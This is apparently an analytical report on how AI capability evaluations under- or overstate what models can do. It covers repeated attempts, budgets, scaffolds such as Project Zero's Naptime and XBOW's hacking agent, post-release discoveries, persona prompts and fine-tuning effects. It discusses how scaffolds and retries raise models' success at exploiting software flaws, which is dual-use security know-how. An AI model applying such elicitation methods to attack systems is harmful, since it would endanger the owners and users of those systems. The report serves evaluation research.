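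The runs in which the model did not learn whether it was right test the objection. The table compares how much the cumulative success rate rose between the first submission and the end of the run. On HealthBench, which awards partial marks, a run counts as a success if its best answer scored about the median or higher.

| Benchmark | Rise, model not told if right (points) | Rise, model told (points) | Untold runs that ended in repeated answers |
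|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 94% |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 66% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 92% |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 | 15.7 | 100% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 98% |

The objection is strongest for Humanity's Last Exam, where more than 60% of the gain from repeated submission depended on telling the model when it was wrong. This feedback made a smaller but statistically significant difference on SWE-Bench Pro. On the other three benchmarks, it did not significantly change the chance of eventually succeeding, but one of them, FrontierMath, had only twelve problems, so a modest effect there would probably have gone undetected.

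Models were allowed up to 999 submissions, but they achieved 90% of their total gain within three on FrontierMath and HealthBench, and within 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. Without feedback, most runs ended because the model kept giving the same answer. Reaching the right answer to an open-ended question within a dozen tries also takes some knowledge, because there are so many possible wrong answers.

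However, the runs without feedback do not remove search completely, because they still counted as successes if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. In a separate analysis, McFadyen and colleagues scored these runs by only the first or only the last submission. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep correct answers.

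How much repeated attempts matter depends on whether the user can recognise a correct answer. A programmer can run the tests on a software repair, and an attacker will know whether an intrusion worked, so a success on the tenth try is still useful to them. A patient who receives three different pieces of medical advice usually can't tell which one is right. McFadyen and colleagues similarly argue that feedback is most realistic where something outside the model can check its work. Their cybersecurity data come only from runs with feedback, so the data don't measure how much feedback contributed.

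McFadyen and colleagues compared spending a fixed budget on one long run with splitting it evenly across ten short runs, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. The ten short runs raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. Some of the HealthBench gain may be luck, because this method takes the best of ten noisy grades. The gain on the other three benchmarks was 3 to 6 points.

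Newer models generally gained less from splitting a token budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, the three newest did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. An evaluator who saves money by giving a new model many short attempts may therefore miss what it could do in a single long one.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Budgets and repeated attempts also affected results on FrontierMath Erdős, a much harder benchmark that Epoch AI released in September 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose its 68 unsolved problems, all associated with Paul Erdős, who posed hundreds of such problems. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets software check proofs. The objection about search is weak here, because the model can check its own proofs in Lean and a guess will not pass.

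Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each with one attempt per problem, a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, usually with larger budgets and sometimes with a different agent setup. Across all attempts, it solved five problems at least once.

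| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the fixed budget would have excluded all of them. But the budget was not the only reason for the difference. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that Epoch's software had charged the model at an older model's prices, which were about half as high, so failed attempts in the main run had spent $545 to $572. In that run, GPT-6 Astra solved problem 1 for $405, but Epoch did not count the solution because it was over budget. The model failed on problem 548 despite spending more than the $363 that a later solution cost, which points to luck or the agent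 setup. The solution to problem 571 cost more than the main run had allowed.

Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that "spending more finds more", but the returns were poor. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times Epoch's figure for the main run, and produced two and a half times as many solutions. Epoch also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems without solving any. If the model had a 5% chance on each attempt, about nine attempts would have succeeded. But each problem got only two to five attempts, and a problem that the model could solve one time in five would remain unsolved after three attempts about half the time.

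The Lean requirement may also hide some mathematical ability. Epoch cites an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model solved in an 18-page proof. Translating that proof into Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it relied on an advanced result that nobody had yet written in Lean. A model with a $300 budget might find an argument but run out of money before finishing the translation.

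According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. GPT-6 Astra had solved five problems in Epoch's attempts, so it failed on some that others were able to solve. This is only weak evidence that a larger budget would have been enough for Astra, since the other solutions may have come from stronger models, human help or much greater effort.

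## What have users found after release that testing had missed?

Researchers who study prompts, scaffolds or budgets decide in advance what to change. After a model's release, far more people change all of these at once for their own purposes, and some get results well above the published scores. A clean comparison needs a pre-release test result and a later result, with the same model doing the same tasks in both. Few well-known cases meet that standard. The earlier result is often a public benchmark score or the researchers' own rerun, not the developer's pre-release test, and sometimes the tasks differ too.

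### Step-by-step prompting

By early 2022, large language models had a reputation for failing at problems that take several steps. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested text-davinci-002, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. The model got 17.7% right when the prompt asked directly for the answer and 78.7% right when they added the sentence "Let's think step by step". On GSM8K, a harder set of word problems, the same sentence raised the score from 10.4% to 40.7%.

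The sentence made the model write out its reasoning, and a second prompt then gave that reasoning back to the model and asked for the final answer. Eight ordinary few-shot examples helped much less, raising the MultiArith score only to 33.8%. Examples that also showed the reasoning, a method Wei and colleagues had published shortly before, raised it to 93.0%.

Not every gain in the study was a gain in reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the sentence seemed to raise the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when the researchers used a different phrase to draw out the final answer, the model scored 54.3% without the sentence and 52.3% with it, so the low first score came from the way the test collected answers. On MultiArith, the score without the sentence rose only to 22.7% with the different phrase, so the gain from the sentence was real. On CommonsenseQA, the sentence lowered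 the score by about four points.

The exact wording mattered too. According to *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), the same model scored 57.5% on MultiArith when prompted with "Let's think" and 82.0% with a longer instruction that an automated search found.

All the reasoning came from the model, so the sentence revealed an ability the model already had. Nobody could have expected a tester to know the technique when GPT-3 came out in 2020. Developers now train many models to reason at length before they answer, so tests of those models include the technique by default, unless the tester turns reasoning off, as Starace did to save money.

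### A security benchmark with room for improvement

In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting flaws in small programs. Scores were low, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Their prompt gave the model a program's source code, required a single input that would exploit it, and allowed no reasoning.

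Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, thought this made the task unrealistically hard. They built Naptime, a scaffold that let a model reason, browse the code, run Python programs and watch the target in a debugger, with up to 16 steps per attempt. A program checked each solution. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's scores, where 1 is perfect. A best-of-20 score counts the best of 20 attempts at each task.

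| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, after a correction to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published result | 0.05 | 0.16 | not available |
| Meta's prompt, rerun, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Meta's prompt, better crash detection, one attempt | not run | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, best of 20 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
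| Naptime, best of 20 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

(The best-of-20 figures for Meta's prompt on memory corruption also used the better crash detection.)

Project Zero's headline result was a twentyfold improvement on buffer overflow, from 0.05 to 1.00, using a better scaffold called Naptime and 20 attempts. Most of the gain came from the scaffold, since one attempt in Naptime scored 0.71, while 20 attempts with the original prompt scored 0.20. On memory corruption, the scaffold added little to a single attempt once crash detection was the same, and helped mainly when combined with repeated attempts.

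The test itself also had faults, some of which lowered scores and some of which raised them. Better crash detection raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score on memory corruption from 0.16 to 0.32, so the original test had been missing successes. But some programs contained a check that crashed on almost any unusual input, which gave models an easy, unintended solution. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best-of-20 score in Naptime fell from 0.76 to 0.55, so a surprisingly high score may be due to a mistake in the test.

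On buffer overflow, weaker models gained much less from the scaffold. The best of 20 attempts by GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 in Naptime and 0.19 without it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.01 to 0.26, and reached up to 0.72 when the researchers added a sentence, missing from the original prompt, saying that it had to find and exploit a vulnerability. On memory corruption, before the test was corrected, both models gained more, with GPT-3.5 Turbo rising from 0.38 to 0.56 and Gemini 1.5 Flash from 0.22 to 0.53.

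Glazunov and Brand warned that small puzzles, each with a guaranteed flaw, are far from real security research. But Willison (2024) reported that later that year a successor to Naptime, built around Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a previously unknown flaw in the database program SQLite, in time for its developers to fix it before release.

### GPT-5 and XBOW

GPT-5 is the best-known case with a true pre-release result. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published with the model on 7 August 2025, reports two kinds of hacking test. Models tried more than 100 public puzzles, with 16 runs on each, and attempted complete attacks on five simulated networks, with 30 runs on each. The main reasoning version of GPT-5 did about as well as the older o3 on both. It failed on all five networks unless it received hints. OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5 models did not reach its threshold for high cybersecurity risk, but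 added that the puzzle results were probably lower bounds because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially.

Eight days later, XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, published much stronger results. In *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) report that XBOW's agent succeeded 79% of the time on the company's own benchmark with GPT-5, compared with 55% with its previous set-up. In one run, the GPT-5 agent found 70% of the vulnerabilities that the previous agent found, while the previous agent found 23% of those that the GPT-5 agent found. On live websites, the GPT-5 agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

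De Moor and Ziegler credit XBOW's platform with unlocking abilities that OpenAI's tests had missed, but the 79% and 55% do not show this. Both figures come from XBOW's platform, and the previous set-up used a mixture of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models, so the difference measures the effect of changing the model, not the effect of the platform. XBOW did not report how GPT-5 performs on the same tasks with a simple scaffold.

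The two companies also compared GPT-5 with different models, OpenAI with o3 and XBOW with the Sonnet and Gemini mixture. Showing that GPT-5's advantage over o3 appeared only in a better scaffold would require testing both models on the same tasks, in both a simple scaffold and XBOW's. The closest available evidence is de Moor and Ziegler's remark that XBOW "didn’t get much joy" out of o3, which suggests that GPT-5 beat o3 in XBOW's scaffold, but by an unknown amount.

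GPT-5's system card included some independent evidence that the model was better at hacking than OpenAI's own tests showed. OpenAI had hired Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, to test the model before release. GPT-5 solved 17 of Pattern Labs' 18 easy challenges, 8 of the 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It solved several that o3 had failed, and did better on those that both could solve. Pattern Labs still concluded that GPT-5 would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. In its own account, the company describes runs in which the model identified the right approach but did not follow it, sometimes because it doubted the approach would work.

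XBOW's scaffold sends an agent back to a target repeatedly, from different angles, which could make up for this kind of failure. OpenAI noticed something similar when the smaller GPT-5 thinking mini beat the main model on the simulated networks. OpenAI thought this was probably because the main model's runs were usually shorter, so the main model may have lacked persistence more than hacking skill. De Moor and Ziegler add that GPT-5 was unusually good at writing long, correct sequences of commands, which would matter more in a scaffold that lets the model use them.

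This evidence supports XBOW's claim that GPT-5 was a real improvement but does not confirm how large the improvement was. XBOW's benchmark is private, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that its platform makes models better. CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* reports that in XBOW's later tests, GPT-5 still missed 40% of vulnerabilities on the platform, compared with 10% for the newer GPT-5.5.

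The system card also reports that in the GPT-5 tests, ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI product, succeeded once in 30 runs on one of the simulated networks. It had failed all 16 runs on that network before its own release. If its true success rate was one in 30, it had a 58% chance of failing all 16 earlier runs, so the later success could have happened without any change to the model or scaffold.

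### Discoveries in 2026

The closest recent parallel to step-by-step prompting is the jump in GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves. OpenAI itself found the ability that testing had missed, shortly after the original score was published.

CyberScoop reports that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 search 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Agents that worked separately, each on assigned parts of the code, found 21. Agents that coordinated and shared information found 266, nearly 13 times as many, while apparently using about four times as many tokens (27 million versus 6.5 million). The extra tokens probably account for some of the gain, and the separate agents also searched only core parts of each project. Still, a tester who ran single agents would have badly underestimated what the same models could find as a group.

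Coordination doesn't always help. In another Anthropic experiment that CyberScoop describes, groups of agents developed a video game. Mythos and Opus 4.8 got better results than older models, but hardly coordinated.

XBOW also found in its 2026 tests that cheaper models can outperform the leading ones when users spend the savings on more time and more attempts. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, told CyberScoop that this had not worked six months earlier because open models could not stay on track during long tasks. This fits AISI's finding that larger budgets help newer models more. A cheap model's low score on a short run can therefore become misleading once the model is good enough to benefit from a longer run.

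### Why the later results were higher

Most of these gains have more than one cause. The causes differ in whether a careful tester could have acted on them before release.

| Cause | Examples | Could testers have done the same before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Better scaffold | Naptime's tools; reasoning kept between moves on ARC-AGI-3 | Yes, with time and skill |
| More tokens or attempts | Best of 20 attempts in Naptime; longer runs for cheap models | Yes, if they could afford it |
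| Domain experts | Security specialists who designed the tools at Project Zero and XBOW | Partly, by hiring such people |
| Later technique | Step-by-step prompting | No |
| Number of users | No clear example | Only by simulating many users |
| Faulty test | Missed crashes in CyberSecEval 2 | Yes, by checking the test |

Experts often build their knowledge into the scaffold, which makes expertise and scaffold hard to separate. Project Zero modelled Naptime on the way human researchers work, and XBOW's security specialists and engineers built tools that are easier for a language model to operate than the ones people use. A general-purpose scaffold from a pre-release test would have lacked both that workflow and those tools.

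The number of users is the hardest cause to study. If a model succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts, a test with 16 runs has less than a 2% chance of including a success, while 10,000 users who each try once would get about ten successes in total. But a user who succeeds usually doesn't know how many others failed, so published successes don't show how likely success was.

Only step-by-step prompting clearly depended on something testers could not have known at the time. In the other cases, testers did not use tools, budgets or checks that were already available. The record is therefore slightly reassuring about well-funded tests, but not at all about quick ones. No test can include techniques that nobody has invented yet, so some developers add safety margins.

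### When scores promised more than followed

Models can also do better on tests than they do for users. In mid-2025, leading models outperformed human experts on written questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card includes tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, in which o3 scored 42.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while human experts scored 22.6% on questions chosen for their specialities.

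That same summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether such models helped people in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the developers' safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks such as growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, which together represent the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

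Because so few people finished, the trial's result is compatible with anything from a large drop in success to more than a doubling, so it does not show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

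Other measurements slightly favoured the models. People who had them succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people with models than without reached the step. After seeing how few people finished, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models most likely gave a modest benefit, but they may have given none.

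Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between the written tests and the laboratory. The tests may measure the wrong thing, since a correct answer doesn't teach someone to keep cells free of contamination. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Alternatively, novices may not know how to get good answers from the models. Two fifths of the people with the models never uploaded an image, and the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which suggests that more use alone would not have improved their results.

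In the notation s(m, t, c), the written questions and the laboratory work are different tasks, and the user is part of the context. Because the users were novices, the trial measures how much a model helps people who do not know what to ask. Hong and colleagues therefore say that their result does not estimate the worst case. A more experienced user, a laboratory assistant built on a model, or a newer model might do better.

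### Was Mythos overrated?

A dispute over Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it can be to tell whether a claimed ability is real. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws, and at first gave only selected partners access. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many security tests and had caused no catastrophe.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared the public evidence. On an index of about 15 security benchmarks, most of which test exploiting flaws, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (uncertainty range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had looked at results for an earlier internal version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others had used benchmarks on which both models scored too close to the maximum for a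 real difference to show.

The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. In May, serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations that worked with Anthropic were 262% above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, so the organisations were also searching much harder. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined. The lead maintainer of curl saw no evidence that Mythos found more than earlier tools had.

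The company AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities. If so, part of Mythos's apparent leap was an ability that older models already had and few people had looked for. But recognising a flaw is usually easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's result does not show that the small models would have found the same flaws unaided.

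CyberScoop reports that XBOW found Mythos excellent at finding vulnerabilities but less effective at exploiting them. This finding and Epoch's can both be true despite their apparent conflict, because Epoch compared Mythos with earlier models, while XBOW seems to have compared two of Mythos's skills. XBOW also tests websites, whereas several of Epoch's benchmarks concern browsers and operating systems.

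### What these cases leave out

These cases show that large gaps between tests and later use can occur, but not how often they do. Someone who doubles a model's score has a reason to publish, especially if they sell the software that did it, while someone who tries for a month and only matches the developer's score usually has nothing to announce. De Moor and Ziegler mention in passing that early reasoning models made XBOW's platform worse, but in an article about a model that made it better.

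Selection can also make gains look larger than they are. Suppose 50 teams each test a new scaffold on 100 tasks, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each task with or without it. The team with the biggest improvement would on average see a gain of about 16 points by luck alone, and would be the most likely to write a paper. Luck of this kind cannot explain a jump from 17.7% to 78.7%, but it could explain a good part of many smaller gains.

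Selection also works in the other direction. Disappointing results attract attention when a developer made a bold claim, as with Mythos, and people who find a dangerous ability may keep it to themselves. The overall direction of the bias is therefore uncertain, although surprising gains in commercially valuable areas are probably overrepresented.

### An audit of the literature

One way around this problem is to examine many papers without choosing them for their results. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers published since 2022 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education or science, and obtained the full text of 4,766. They used a language model to extract the details and checked a sample by hand. They then compared the most capable model in each paper with the most capable one available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities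 Index, which combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150 points.

The median paper studied a model 10.45 points behind the best one available, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model studied. Someone who read that AI fails at a task would often be reading about a model that others had already surpassed.

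The size of the gap depends heavily on assumed test dates. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that the rest were tested 180 days before publication. For the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who record the date may be more careful, and so more likely to use a recent model, but wrong assumptions about dates could also explain some of the difference.

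The papers were also vague about elicitation. Among those that tested models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts said whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Ko and colleagues' audit of 159 papers in leading medical journals, which found that 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 6.3% said whether the model had web access. Readers of most such papers can't tell whether a low score came from the model or from a bare prompt.

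*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) used a different measure, the time between a model's release and a paper's publication, and found that it also grew across 11,628 medical records from 2023 to mid-2026.

Neither study shows that the papers' conclusions were wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor's audit measures how much room the literature leaves for later discoveries. They did not rerun any tests, so they could not count the discoveries it has missed, and they note that a newer model with better elicitation might fail in the same way. They also predicted that papers with negative conclusions would tend to use weaker models, but could not confirm it.

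### What a fair record would need

A fair record would start with a list of results chosen before anyone knew which would change, such as every hacking task that a set of models failed before release. Testers would rerun a random sample after six months, a year and two years, using the best methods available each time, and publish every result, including unchanged ones. The share of failures that became successes would estimate how often a low score is misleading, and tracking the tokens, tools and attempts used would show why.

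The record would also need to include tasks that models passed in testing. Testers could check whether ordinary users, such as the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial, get the same benefit on those tasks. Otherwise the record would show only where testing had underestimated models.

Testers would also have to repeat the original set-up each time, as Project Zero did when it got 0.02 where Meta had reported 0.05. In its system card, OpenAI notes that its figures for o3 come from the latest version of the model and may differ slightly from those published at launch. Models with the same name may therefore have different weights, and an unchanged test can give a different score.

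Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist of details to include in papers, such as the exact model version, test date, reasoning mode and tools. These details would allow others to repeat a test, but would not ensure that anyone repeats it or publishes an uninteresting result. Tests are easiest to repeat on models with public weights, because developers eventually withdraw other models.

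## Can ability be measured apart from a model's style and willingness?

The argument that tendencies are easy to change holds only if a model can still use a skill it learned in one style when it responds in another. Otherwise, an ability score partly measures whether the test happened to elicit the style in which the model learned the skill.

### Learning a task in one style and doing it in another

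A small experiment posted on an online forum in 2026, inspired by a proposal from Sam Marks of Anthropic, tested this. The researchers fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1-8B and gpt-oss-120b, on two tasks at a time, each in its own style. For example, a model might learn to answer questions about recent events in plain text and to solve a table puzzle in bold type. The researchers then asked it to do each task in the other task's style.

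They picked tasks that the models could do badly or not at all beforehand, because skills a model already has might carry over more easily than new ones:

- Recent facts: 1,429 questions about 2024, mostly from after the models' training data ended.
- Table puzzle: one table turns symbols into numbers and another turns numbers into colours. The model sees two symbols, has to subtract the smaller number from the larger and must give the colour for the result. The instructions never mention subtraction, so the model has to pick it up from the training examples.
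- Chess puzzles, by far the hardest of the three.

The styles also came in three pairs: bold or plain type, hedged or confident wording, and step-by-step reasoning or an answer alone. Unlike bold type, step-by-step reasoning can help solve a puzzle.

The researchers measured transfer with a performance gap, which is 0 if the model does equally well in both styles and 1 if it cannot do the task at all in the untrained style. A simple formula with these endpoints is

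gap = 1 − (accuracy in the other style / accuracy in the trained style)

On this formula, a model that scores 60% in its trained style and 45% in the other has a gap of 0.25.

On the two easy tasks, gpt-oss-120b's skill transferred almost completely between bold and plain answers and between hedged and confident ones, with a slight gap on the table puzzle. But when the model learned the recent facts with step-by-step reasoning, the gap between its answers with and without reasoning kept growing during training, although a question about last year's news hardly needs reasoning. The model had apparently come to rely on the extra text. On chess, the gap was substantial even for bold type and hedged wording. Late in training, after about 5,000 steps, the model kept getting better at chess in its trained style while getting worse in the other style.

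The last result most challenges the assumption that capabilities are robust, but it is also the least secure. The chess task differs from the others in difficulty and also needs longer answers. The models often ignored the instruction to switch style, which makes any gap look smaller. If half the answers stayed in the trained style and kept their full accuracy, a measured gap of 0.1 would mean a gap of 0.2 among the answers that did switch. The researchers dropped results once fewer than half the answers followed the instruction, which left only about 1,000 training steps for bold type on chess and almost nothing for reasoning. They call the tasks toy tasks and used supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), whereas developers now teach many skills through reinforcement learning.

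A gap can also come from an unfamiliar prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke) describes conditionalization, in which a model shows a learned trait only when certain features of its training prompts, even arbitrary ones, are present. The chess test paired a task with a style instruction that the model had never seen together in training, so some of the loss may have come from the unfamiliar combination rather than from bold type or hedging.

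The forum experiment grew out of a practical question about inoculation prompting. In this method, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for an unwanted behaviour, so that the model learns to connect the behaviour with the instruction. They then remove the instruction in use. The method is worthwhile only if the useful skills remain after the instruction is removed. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in four settings that it reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of the wanted skills. Some of those settings used more realistic tasks, such as coding, so the chess result may apply more to narrow skills taught from scratch than to skills in general. Most abilities that evaluators care about come from pretraining, which covers many styles, so they should be less tied to any one style.

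### Does telling a model who it is change what it can do?

Role instructions such as "You are an expert in biology" can test skills that models already have. The results depend on how long the instruction is and what the evaluator counts.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that giving a model an expert role lowered its accuracy on MMLU exam questions from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest role description and to 66.3% with the longest. In one example, a model without a role correctly worked out that two dice total at least 3 with probability 35/36. When given the role of a maths expert, the same model claimed that nine outcomes total less than 3, when only one does. Roles helped with writing, extracting information and matching a requested format. A safety-monitor role raised the share of harmful requests refused on one benchmark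 from 53.2% to 70.9%, a much bigger change than on MMLU, although the two results come from different roles.

Hu and colleagues speculate that a role pushes a model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. But almost any role, relevant or not, improved the reasoning, coding and science scores of models trained to reason at length, which suggests that the longer prompt made them reason for longer.

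In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Giving a model an expert role helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. But irrelevant details, such as a first name or a favourite colour, often lowered scores, in some cases by almost 30 points. That figure is based on the worst result among twelve names or six colours, so chance alone would produce some drop. A regression over all the roles also found a significant drop, so chance is not the whole explanation. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

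Those tests have right answers. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended work in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took real requests in which users had assigned a role, wrote a second version of each without the role, and attached the same checkable constraints to both, such as a word limit or a banned word. A program checked the constraints and a language model graded the rest. The table shows the change in score when the role was present, in points on a 100-point scale.

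| Model | Following the constraints | Expert depth | Correct claims about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −30.1 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −29.3 | +10.5 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −28.9 | +19.3 | +9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −27.1 | +19.6 | +8.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −27.0 | +18.5 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −24.5 | +19.8 | +6.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +7.7 | +4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −0.2 | −4.6 |

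When given roles, every model got worse at following constraints, and most wrote with more expertise. Ji and colleagues also report that roles led models to invent more real-world details, but those scores moved by at most 2.5 points. The requests ran over several turns with a simulated user whose later messages depended on what the model had written, so only the first turn is a strict comparison.

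It isn't clear whether the drop in the first column is a loss of ability. Domingues and colleagues included IFEval, the test these constraints are modelled on, in their measure of general ability. But the models were able to obey the constraints, since they obeyed them much more often without the role. A cardiologist writing a guideline probably doesn't care about a ban on commas, and a model imitating one may ignore the ban. On this reading, the role changed the model's priorities, and the change was counted as a loss of ability.

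### Skills that fine-tuning seems to remove

Fine-tuning for a friendlier tone raises the same problem. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, fine-tuned five models on 1,617 conversations whose answers they had rewritten to sound warmer. On four tests of facts, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine, errors rose by 7.4 points on average. Scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, barely changed in four of the five models, but Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. When users sounded sad, the gap in errors between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. *Nature* has since published the study, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026).

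Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth changed the models' behaviour but left their general capabilities intact. Their evidence supports this well for errors that appear when a user states a false belief, since a model that answers correctly without the stated belief evidently knows the answer. The evidence is weaker for plain questions, because errors on the medical test rose by 8.6 points. MMLU also includes medicine, so medical knowledge looks damaged on one test and intact on the other.

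*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the declines came from the fine-tuning data rather than the warm tone. Shi and colleagues trained on about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, and also trained models on the original answers, which had no particular tone. After training on the original answers, Llama-3.1-8B lost 14 points on GSM8K and a DeepSeek-R1 model lost 27, though a Qwen model lost nothing. The first two models lost less when trained on the warm answers. Ibrahim and colleagues had run a similar check with a cold tone on two larger models and found little or no harm, so the amount of training and the size of the model may explain the disagreement.

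Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. With a warm tone throughout, GSM8K scores fell by no more than four points in any of the three models. Scores on MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, fell by 23, 9 and 13 points. With only 125 MASK questions, the smallest of these drops could be chance, but a little training lowered honesty scores more than arithmetic scores, as the assumption predicts.

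Shi and colleagues also tried prompting for warmth without changing the weights. Prompting for warmth everywhere cut GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, from 73.2% to 62.0%. The same prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K from 39.0% to 64.6% and halved its score on medical reasoning. They think the long prompt helped Llama reason. GSM8K answers counted only if they matched exactly, so part of the gain may instead come from how the model formatted its answers.

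When fine-tuning lowers a score, the model may still have the skill. In the controlled experiment in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model learned a second set of facts, and its accuracy on the first set fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. The researchers then retrained it briefly on half of the first set and tested it on the other half. The retraining included none of the tested facts, so a model that had lost them would have scored near zero. This model scored high, so most of the facts had survived.

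Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how facts can be hidden and kept at the same time. They taught a model facts about two groups of invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people whose facts overlapped with those of one group only. Recall of the other group collapsed early, partly came back while the model continued to see nothing but new facts, and then slowly declined. In their simplified version of the model, the internal code for fact i is

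kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

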